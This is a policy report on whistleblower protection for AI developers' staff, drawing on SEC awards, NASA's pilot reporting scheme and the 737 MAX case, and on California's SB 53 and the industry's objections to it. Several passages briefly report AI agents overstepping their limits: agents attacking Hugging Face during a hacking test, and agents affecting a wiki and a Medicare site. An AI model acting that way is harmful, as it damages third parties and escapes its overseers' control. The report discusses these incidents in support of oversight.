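Congress created the SEC's whistleblower awards in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. An accountant who discovers that her company records sales before customers have agreed to buy can send the SEC a tip, under her own name or anonymously through a lawyer. If the tip looks promising, investigators may ask her to explain transactions or point them to documents and witnesses. She can claim an award if the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million. Awards are 10 to 30% of the money the agency collects, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

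If the SEC wins $15 million and the company pays only $12 million of it, the accountant receives between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. She would probably get the higher figure. The SEC presumes the maximum percentage when it expects the award to be $5 million or less, unless the whistleblower delayed unreasonably, took part in the fraud or interfered with the company's own reporting system. She would receive no award if the company paid nothing, as happened in 2025 to a whistleblower whose information had saved investigators a great deal of time.

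The SEC's Rule 21F-17, which OpenAI employees cited in their complaint about exit agreements, bars companies from impeding people who want to report possible violations to the agency. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality form that threatened staff with discipline if they discussed an internal investigation without permission from the company's lawyers, even though the SEC knew of no one the form had kept from reporting. In 2024 a JPMorgan subsidiary paid $18 million over agreements that barred some clients from volunteering information to the SEC.

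The SEC made 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 (Smoak, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026). The year before, it awarded about $60 million to 48 people. In fiscal 2024, it awarded over $255 million to 47 people (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024). A few very large awards explain most of these swings. In April 2026, the SEC ordered an award of more than $50 million to one whistleblower (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip*, 2026). By August, three people accounted for nearly 90% of the award money for fiscal 2026 (Wang, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, 2026).

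Most people who send the SEC a tip receive no award. In fiscal 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips, granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275. About one in seven of the claimants it decided on that year succeeded, and most tips never led to a claim.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to find out who first exposes fraud. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed cases that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds, nearly all of which settled without an admission of wrongdoing. They searched about 800 news articles per case to identify the person or organisation that started the exposure.

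Employees exposed 17% of the frauds in the study, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Journalists exposed 13%, as did regulators from outside finance. The employees' share may be too low, because a journalist who received a secret tip from an employee would get the credit. The study credits only whoever exposed a fraud first, so it attributes the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, even though the public remembers Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, as the whistleblower. It also omits frauds that nobody discovered and those that a manager or board stopped early.

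The study's best evidence on rewards comes from healthcare. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of the money it recovers. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of the frauds in other industries. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues adjusted for differences between industries, so money probably matters. But nobody assigned the rewards at random, and a hospital billing clerk may be able to spot fraud more easily than an engineer at a car company.

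The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of public companies a right to sue if their employer punished them for reporting fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it brought more of them forward, but their data end in 2004, so the law had little time to work. By contrast, the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after a new standard in October 2002 gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. The increase wasn't due to the standard alone, because Enron's collapse had just destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which must have frightened other auditors.

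In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that coming forward led to dismissal, resignation under pressure or a serious change in duties. This is higher than the retaliation rate Beri and Baker found, but the two studies counted different things, and the 82% figure relies on the employees' allegations.

### Whether reporting reduces wrongdoing

A busy whistleblowing hotline might mean that a company has many problems, or that it hears about them early enough to fix them. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million reports from over 1,000 American public companies, supplied by the largest operator of such hotlines. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines. In an earlier version of the study, a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was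 associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

The result should reassure a board that sees reports increase, but it doesn't show that a hotline prevents lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, and the researchers could not read the reports to see whether any averted a disaster. More than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment or discrimination, and only 0.7% concerned accounting. An AI company's hotline might likewise receive many complaints about managers and only two reports a year about dangerous models, in which case the total would be a poor measure of safety.

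There is better causal evidence that the SEC's awards deter fraud. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, relies on the fact that some states already paid insiders who exposed fraud against the state, including its pension funds. Companies with such a fund among their shareholders already had reason to fear a paid informer, so the federal awards changed less for them. After 2010, the probability of accounting fraud fell by about 12 to 22% at the newly exposed companies relative to those already at risk.

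Comparing the two groups removes the effect of anything that affected both equally, such as the recovery from the financial crisis. The comparison would be misleading if some other change around 2010 affected only one group, for example if state pension funds began to supervise their companies more closely. Nobody can directly observe undetected fraud, either. The design still provides much better evidence of causation than the hotline study does. That evidence is about the effect of large payments combined with an agency that investigates, and no AI law yet offers both.

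### Do rewards empty the internal channels?

Companies feared that staff would save their evidence for the SEC and collect a reward instead of telling a manager and stopping the fraud sooner. Stubben and Welch found that accounting reports made up a smaller share of hotline reports after Dodd-Frank, which fits this fear. But the finding is weak evidence that anyone bypassed the hotline, because the share would also fall if staff made the same number of accounting reports and more complaints about harassment.

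The SEC designed its whistleblower programme to limit the incentive to skip internal reporting. Reporting internally can increase an award, and if the employee then contacts the SEC within 120 days, it treats her report as made on the day she reported internally. In several of its earlier annual reports, the SEC said that about 80% of the employees who received awards had first raised the matter internally or knew that their superiors were already aware of it. The figure covers only employees who received awards, but it suggests that most whistleblowers don't bypass their company to seek one.

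The Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank's retaliation remedies cover only people who have reported to the SEC. This ruling probably discourages internal reports more than the awards do. In *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018*, Crowell & Moring warned companies that it gave employees a reason to go to the SEC before, or instead of, their supervisors. SB 53 avoids this mistake by protecting both internal reports and reports to the authorities.

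### Weak and false reports

The SEC does receive many poor tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 it received in fiscal 2025. The same two sent about 14,000 in fiscal 2024 and, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, 7,000 in fiscal 2023. Without theirs, the SEC received about 11,000 tips in both 2023 and 2024 and about 15,000 in 2025.

The SEC can permanently bar a person who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in 2025. These people claim money from cases they had nothing to do with, so the number of bars doesn't measure how many tips were false. The SEC doesn't publish such a measure.

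Studies of the False Claims Act suggest that rewards don't mainly attract bad cases. In an earlier version of their paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) concluded that the rewards helped expose fraud "without increasing frivolous suits". Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, compared regions before and after court rulings that made the rewards easier to win. Whistleblowers filed more lawsuits after those rulings, and the government joined a larger share of them, which suggests that the extra cases weren't worthless.

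These lawsuits take time and lawyers' fees, though, which deters people with nothing to report, while sending a tip through a website is quick and free. The SEC has enough staff to handle two people who send it thousands of tips a year. An AI office with three people reading its inbox could miss a serious warning among that many messages, whether or not it offered a reward.

### Pilots' reports to NASA

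On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Dulles airport outside Washington and killed all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA has expertise in aviation and no power to punish pilots.

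A pilot who has flown through her assigned altitude, for instance, sends NASA an account of what happened. An analyst may call her for details. NASA then removes everything that identifies her from the account, date-stamps the part of the form that carries her name and returns it to her, and adds the anonymous account to a public database. If the report points to an urgent hazard, such as two confusingly similar radio beacons, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

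The stamped slip matters if the FAA finds out about the error by some other route. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

- She sent the report within ten days.
- The violation was unintentional.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence.
- The FAA has found no other violation by her in the past five years.

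FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports themselves as evidence against a pilot, unless they concern crimes or accidents. NASA passes those reports on with the names attached.

NASA's aviation reporting scheme has received about two million reports since 1976. That is good evidence that people trust it, but the total doesn't measure how many accidents the scheme has prevented, because flying also became safer for many other reasons over that time. NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. The scheme also depends on others to act on what it finds. Most of its reports are admissions of error, which are much easier for an employer to accept than accusations against its managers.

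### What insiders knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

The FAA had to certify that the aircraft was safe, but it delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. This saved the FAA from hiring thousands of engineers. It also made the employees answerable both to the FAA, which they represented in this work, and to Boeing, which paid them and decided their promotions.

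The House transportation committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020, describes several moments when someone at Boeing knew enough to raise the alarm. During a simulator session in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session but did not tell the agency. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the design did not change. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful at low speeds, and key FAA officials did not know about the change.

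Boeing's 2016 survey of its employees helps explain the silence. Among the respondents who represented the FAA, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the aircraft, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. Pierson later told Congress that when he said the military would have stopped in such conditions, the executive replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Production continued. Acting on Pierson's advice might not have prevented either crash, because his warning concerned the factory, and investigators mainly blamed the design of MCAS and how pilots and airlines responded to it.

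The engineer's question in 2015 was the more valuable warning, but it would have been hard to handle as a whistleblower's report because he was asking colleagues about a design, not accusing anyone of breaking a rule. Many safety problems and worrying AI test results first come up as questions like his. A law that protects people only after they allege a violation or a serious danger does little for an engineer who isn't yet sure there is one.

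In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months later.

### What Congress changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which extended the existing aviation whistleblower law to manufacturers and their suppliers. That law had covered airlines and their contractors but had not clearly covered a manufacturer's design engineers. The federal AI bill borrows the whistleblower law's procedure.

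Other changes addressed the divided loyalties of the employees who represent the FAA. The FAA must now approve each of them, and neither the agency nor the company may stop them from contacting FAA staff for advice. Supervisors who threaten or harass them over this work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must also disclose systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and must run a confidential reporting system for staff as part of a wider safety programme.

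In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported on Boeing. It found that Boeing had reorganised the management of these employees, leaving fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still influence their pay and the order of layoffs. The panel also found that, more than three years after the act passed, staff were confused about the company's several reporting channels.

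### What would work for AI

Finance and aviation gave their whistleblowers several things that frontier AI mostly lacks.

| | Finance | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written standard | Accounting rules shared by all public companies | Federal rules on design and operation | Mostly each developer's own safety framework |
| Independent check | A yearly audit | FAA certification, partly delegated to manufacturers | In Illinois, an audit of procedures from 2028 |
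| What a reporter can gain | A share of the sanctions | Limited immunity for her own errors | No reward or immunity of this kind |
| How outsiders can count failures | Corrected accounts, fines and investors' losses | Accidents per flight | Incidents that developers choose or have to disclose |

The ban on contracts that block reports would be the easiest part to copy. It needs no technical standard or fund, and the SEC has shown that an agency can enforce it by reading the contract. The amendments proposed to the federal AI bill would add such a ban.

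Awards would be much harder to copy. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, which leaves plenty to share with informants. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation does not pass the SEC's threshold for awards, so a similar scheme would pay nothing for a single violation. Without the threshold, it would pay at most $300,000, a little over half of an Anthropic engineer's median yearly pay. European fines are large enough, since 3% of a $5 billion turnover is $150 million, but the EU does not pay whistleblowers a share.

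An award based on sanctions would also pay nothing for the reports that do the most good. If a company repeats a test and delays a release because of a tester's warning, nobody has broken the law and there is no fine to share. A fixed payment for warnings that independent experts confirm would suit AI better, although someone would have to fund the payments and find the experts.

NASA's scheme offers a model for reporting mistakes like that of OpenAI's on-call staff, who let a hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June. They might have been willing to describe that decision to a neutral body that promised not to punish them, and other developers could have learned from it before July. But the FAA's promise is valuable to pilots because the government can suspend their licences, whereas AI engineers have no licence and fear their employer instead. Some airlines have addressed the same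 fear among pilots by signing agreements with the FAA and the pilots' union. All three review reports together, and the airline gives up most of its right to discipline the pilot. An AI version would need a similar promise from developers.

Removing names would also protect fewer people in AI than in aviation. One pilot among tens of thousands can describe an altitude error without revealing who she is, but a report that describes an unreleased model with an unusual ability to hide its reasoning could narrow the source to a handful of people at one company. The neutral body would have to keep the accounts secret and publish only general lessons, which would be less useful to other engineers.

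The 737 MAX case resembles frontier AI more closely than either reporting scheme does, because in both cases the company's own staff run the tests that are supposed to reassure the government. Boeing's representatives had a formal duty to the FAA, but an AI company's testers owe the state nothing beyond what their employer must disclose. California could let people who run tests under a safety framework consult a state expert freely, as the 2020 act does for Boeing's staff. A tester could then ask about a strange result without first having to decide that it was a violation or a catastrophic risk.

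It will be hard to tell whether any of this works in AI. Berger and Lee could compare thousands of companies over many years, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and no catastrophe of the size SB 53 describes has happened yet. If California's yearly total of insiders' reports rises, it could mean that the models are becoming more dangerous or that staff are becoming less afraid to report, and the state will have to read the reports to tell which.

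## Whether protection builds or damages trust in the AI industry

Supporters of whistleblower protection argue that a company's clean record is more credible if its own staff could safely have contradicted it. Trade groups answer that protection invites abuse and can damage a responsible company's reputation. Some lawyers who represent whistleblowers worry that weak laws reassure people without making it safe to speak. The supporters have the better argument in theory, as long as false reports stay fairly rare. The evidence on trust comes mostly from opinion polls, which don't test the argument.

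### Trust and trustworthiness

People who trust a company rely on what it tells them without checking. A developer is trustworthy if it tells the truth about its models and keeps its safety promises, whether or not anyone believes it. The California Legislature's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 mentions the tobacco industry, which was trusted without being trustworthy. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and smokers who trusted them were harmed. An insider who exposed the secret early would have reduced trust in the industry and probably saved lives.

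If a company deserved to lose trust, the loss of trust after a disclosure is not an argument against whistleblower protection. Protection does harm if it makes people distrust a company that was behaving well or keep trusting one that wasn't. It can also change how a company behaves, because managers who expect a tester to report a missing result have more reason to publish it.

The public, regulators and a company's own staff judge the AI industry on different evidence. The public sees published reports and the news. A regulator may also receive confidential reports and can sometimes demand records, but it has to decide which company to look at first. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety testing before they allow its release.

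Staff depend on one another to report problems. For example, an engineer who designs a chatbot's interface usually can't repeat the safety team's tests, so she assumes that a tester would have spoken up if a result had gone missing. That assumption is reasonable only if testers can speak up without losing their jobs.

### What silence is worth

Some invented numbers show how the argument for protection works. Imagine 100 AI companies that look the same from outside. Twenty are hiding a serious safety failing that at least one employee knows about. The chance that someone reports a real failing is 10% without protection and 60% with it. At each of the 80 sound companies, there is a 5% chance that someone makes a false report, dishonestly or by mistake.

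Without protection, insiders report 2 of the 20 failings and make false reports about 4 of the 80 sound companies. That leaves 94 companies with no report, 18 of which have a failing. If an outsider has heard nothing about a company, the chance that it has a failing is about 19%. She would have estimated 20% before knowing whether anyone had reported, so the lack of a report barely changes her estimate.

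With protection, insiders report 12 of the failings and keep quiet about 8. Now 8 of the 84 quiet companies have a failing, or about 10%, so the same silence has halved her estimate.

She also learns more from each report. Without protection, 2 of the 6 reports are true, so a reported company has a 33% chance of having a failing. With protection, 12 of the 16 reports are true, so the chance is 75%.

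In general, let *p* be the chance of a failing, *r* the chance that someone reports a real one, and *f* the chance of a false report at a sound company. The chance of a failing is then:

- after a report, *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)
- after silence, *p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

Companies might reply that protection also encourages false reports. If it doubles their rate to 10%, 8 sound companies face a false report instead of 4, and the chance that a reported company has a failing drops from 75% to 60%. A report is still far more informative than it was without protection. It would become less informative only if the rate of false reports exceeded 30%, six times the original rate, because protection has also made true reports six times as likely.

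| Invented case | Reports per 100 companies | Chance of a failing after silence | Chance of a failing after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, 5% false reports | 6 | 19% | 33% |
| Protection, 5% false reports | 16 | 10% | 75% |
| Protection, 10% false reports | 20 | 10% | 60% |
| Protection, 30% false reports | 36 | 13% | 33% |
| Protection, 5% false reports, half as many failings | 10 or 11 | 4% | 57% |

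The last row shows what happens if half of the failing companies fix the problem because they expect someone to report it. The industry is then safer, and a company with no reports against it is more likely to be safe, but a smaller share of reports turns out to be true. A state that judged its law by that share would think the law was working less well.

False reports would probably not increase sixfold. The finance studies found no sign that rewards mainly attracted weak lawsuits, and the AI laws offer no reward. But a few people can still send thousands of poor tips to an inbox that anyone can write to, and a sound company has to spend time and money answering a false report.

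The calculation also assumes that someone inside the company knows about the failing. If nobody has noticed a danger, a lack of reports is not evidence that the danger is absent. For example, OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended.

It also assumes that outsiders can tell whether anyone has made a report. California's Attorney General can, but the public cannot, because the reports are confidential and the state's yearly totals will be anonymised. If the state reported a total of nine for 2026, readers would not know how many concerned a particular developer. Protection therefore helps regulators directly, but it helps the public mainly when a regulator acts on what it learns, and only if people trust the regulator.

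A company that wants people to trust it may have its own reasons to support such a law. Anthropic backed SB 53, including its whistleblower protections. In a letter reproduced in the California Legislature's September analysis, the company warned that without the bill, developers might face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic said it already followed many of the practices the bill required, so the law would cost it less than it would cost a rival that did not. Even so, a legal duty not to retaliate is more convincing than a company's own promise, because the company cannot withdraw it.

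### The objections from industry

In the spring of 2025, when SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, the California Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition to it. Trade groups objected after the bill's author added requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports in July. Companies may have minded those requirements more than the whistleblower protection, or their lobbyists may have paid little attention to the bill while it was small.

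The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups then wrote that the whistleblower chapter needed safeguards against "abuse" that could harm a developer's trade secrets, intellectual property and reputation. They worried that even a limited class of protected staff could include anyone who worked on testing a model. They gave no example of abuse and said they were still exploring ways to prevent it. The California Legislature's July 2025 analysis reproduces their letter.

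SB 53 limits who may receive a report, which addresses most of the objection that whistleblowing could expose trade secrets. The Attorney General's office must also "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before it passes a report to another part of government. Each additional official who sees the report still adds some risk of a leak.

In September 2025, the Chamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet warned that the state's new reporting rules could make people less safe without "ironclad safeguards" against hackers and foreign governments. Their warning was about the risk summaries that developers send to the state, but an engineer's report on who can copy a model's weights could be just as useful to a thief.

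This objection is harder to answer because the answer depends on the state's own security. The law restricts the risk summaries to officials who need to see them. The Attorney General's hotline must keep a caller's information confidential during the first review. The Attorney General's office could reduce the danger further by asking for a short description first and inspecting the technical records at the company. Keeping quiet is also risky because the weakness the engineer wants to report stays open until someone fixes it.

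The three groups argued that "specific and substantial danger" is a subjective test, and that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk. They preferred existing law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Chamber of Progress, another trade group, feared that an earlier draft's definition of catastrophic risk was so open to interpretation that it could penalise responsible developers.

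Experts disagree about test results, so some reports may be mistaken. A mistaken report gives an official a reason to ask questions, but does not by itself penalise anyone. The employee also needs reasonable cause for her belief, and Financier Worldwide's *Warn without fear* (2025) says the federal bill would not protect disclosures made in bad faith.

The trade groups also overstated what existing law covers. They wrote that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report safety violations or dangers to the public. Whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg write in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the act may protect AI employees if their report involves shareholder fraud or a breach of securities rules. The groups also cited a section of California's Labor Code on unsafe working conditions, but that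 section would do little for a tester in a safe office who reports that a model can help someone make a weapon.

The same groups complained that SB 53 rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry. Separate rules can confuse employers, but Congress has long protected whistleblowers one industry at a time.

The July letter opposed calling contractors "employees" because that could later cause disputes about their legal status. It suggested protecting a "covered person", a term that would include both employees and contractors. That wording would have met the trade groups' stated concern, but the Legislature dropped contractors altogether.

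A researcher who thinks a colleague might send her rough notes to the state may stop keeping them, and a manager may invite fewer people to the meeting where a release is decided. Auditors would then have fewer records to examine. But people who fear their managers are guarded too, and keep quiet about the problems managers most need to hear about. A company can make outside reports less likely by dealing with internal ones quickly. The balance between these effects probably varies by company.

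**Candour with evaluators.** OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" after dismissing three safety researchers. If the law stopped developers from disciplining staff for what they tell outside evaluators, some developers might stop inviting evaluators. This objection is serious wherever developers can refuse access, and only a legal duty to allow outside testing would fully answer it.

**Public alarm.** In the invented example, protection raises reports from 6 to 16. If all of them reached the newspapers, the industry would seem nearly three times as dangerous as before, even though no company had changed. Investors and customers might react before anyone had checked the claims. But all ten extra reports are true, and confidential channels let officials check them before they become news.

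Keeping staff quiet does not prevent alarm either. Koch lists later incidents in which OpenAI's agents affected a German-language wiki and an Australian Medicare site, and writes that the company kept at least one quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Koch campaigns for whistleblowers and chose examples that support protecting them, but people had reason to trust OpenAI less even where no whistleblower was involved.

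### False assurance from weak protection

A weak whistleblower law can mislead people about what it means when a company has no reports against it. For example, the public might believe that insiders now report 60% of serious failings when they still report only 10%. People would then think a company with no reports has about a 10% chance of a serious failing, but the true chance would be 19%. If the law had raised the reporting rate only to 20%, the true chance would be about 17%.

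Governor Newsom used a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He feared that a law aimed only at the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. The same reasoning applies to a law that protects only some of the people who could notice a danger.

Critics of SB 53, including the San Francisco Public Press, object to its narrow definitions. Ronickher and Rothberg predict that people "will continue to stay silent" because the law covers too few workers and does not explicitly let them recover their losses. Their firm represents whistleblowers, so they have an interest in stronger remedies. They also write that the law protects only reports of catastrophic risk, but it protects reports of disclosure violations too.

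In another respect, the article overstates the law's protection. It describes SB 53 as barring confidentiality agreements that would stop employees "from speaking publicly", but the law bars only agreements that prevent a covered employee from reporting to the recipients it lists, and journalists are not among them. If specialist lawyers can make this mistake, a busy engineer can too. An employee who relied on the article and called a reporter could lose her job and have no claim under the law.

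LawAI describes an ideal law as one under which everyone able to spot any reasonable risk can report it without fear. The further a real law falls short of this, the less anyone should conclude from a lack of reports. Developers could help outsiders interpret a lack of reports by publishing how many of their staff they treat as covered employees. If a company disclosed that it gave the yearly notice of rights to only 60 of its 5,000 staff, a regulator would know to give less weight to the absence of reports.

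Weak protection is worse than none only if people overestimate it. Regulators who know its gaps should not overestimate it. The public is more likely to, although there is little sign in polls that Americans trust AI companies too much.

### What the polls measure

The table below shows results from recent American polls on trust in AI companies and on rules for them. They come from Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) and Gallup. Text in quotation marks is the exact wording of a question.

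| Poll | People asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults, ±3.5 points | Whether they trust the leaders of AI companies | 74% do not |
| Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | 1,690 US adults, ±2.8 points | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |
| Verasight, same survey | The same people | What the rules proposed by AI companies are mainly for | To benefit the companies 43%, to protect the public 9%, both equally 15%, unsure 33% |
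| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Whether reviews of AI systems should be required or voluntary | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults, nationally representative | Whether to keep AI safety and data security rules even if development slows | Keep the rules 80%, put speed first 9%, unsure 11% |

Other surveys found similar results. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which nearly three in four Americans thought technology firms were doing too little to prevent harm. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 76% of respondents in a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll said companies were not transparent enough about how they use AI. The Quinnipiac question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank or a shop, so it is weaker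 evidence of how people view the few companies that build frontier models.

The 74% figure also needs some care because Claims Journal reports it without the exact question, and people may distrust executives while trusting a company's engineers. The interviews also ended before The New York Times reported that OpenAI's employees had warned their managers about monitoring, and before the company dismissed the three researchers. The poll therefore shows that trust was already low, but not how either event affected it.

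Verasight's question about Anthropic concerned a particular dispute, and more than half of the respondents did not know enough about it to answer, so it is weak evidence that Americans generally trust the government more than AI companies. Responses to a broader question in the same survey are better evidence. When the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% wanted the government to have the final say and 16% wanted the companies to have it. Confidential reports to the state would be of limited use in building public trust if people trusted officials no more than developers.

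Most Americans seem to want someone to check what AI companies say. In the Verasight survey, 89% supported making them disclose safety test results, and the same share supported independent review before release. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards. Whistleblower protection would help with such checks, but none of these questions covered it.

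Campaigners cite older figures on whistleblowing. *NWC Launches Congressional Survey on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 81% of likely voters wanted Congress to prioritize stronger laws for employees who report corporate fraud, and that 86% supported stronger protection for federal whistleblowers. Smulison wrote it for the National Whistleblower Center, which helped draft the federal bill.

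He does not mention that the Marist poll behind these figures is from September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Whistleblower Network News' *Marist Survey Results* gives the date and a sample of 723 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. The outlet commissioned the poll. Voters who want to protect an accountant who reports fraud would probably want to protect an AI tester too, but Marist did not ask them about that. Support for protection also would not show that protection builds trust, since people may want it because they distrust companies.

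Neither these polls nor the finance studies, which counted lawsuits, fines and frauds, directly measure the effect of protection on trust. An experiment could test it by giving randomly chosen people different descriptions of the same AI company. Half would read that its staff can safely report dangers to the state, and half that they have signed agreements to keep quiet. Within each half, some would read that nobody has complained in two years, and others that a tester has accused the company of hiding a result.

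If people reason as in the invented example, whistleblower protection should make them trust the quiet company more and take the tester's accusation more seriously. If protection made them trust even the quiet company less, that would support the trade groups' fears about reputation.
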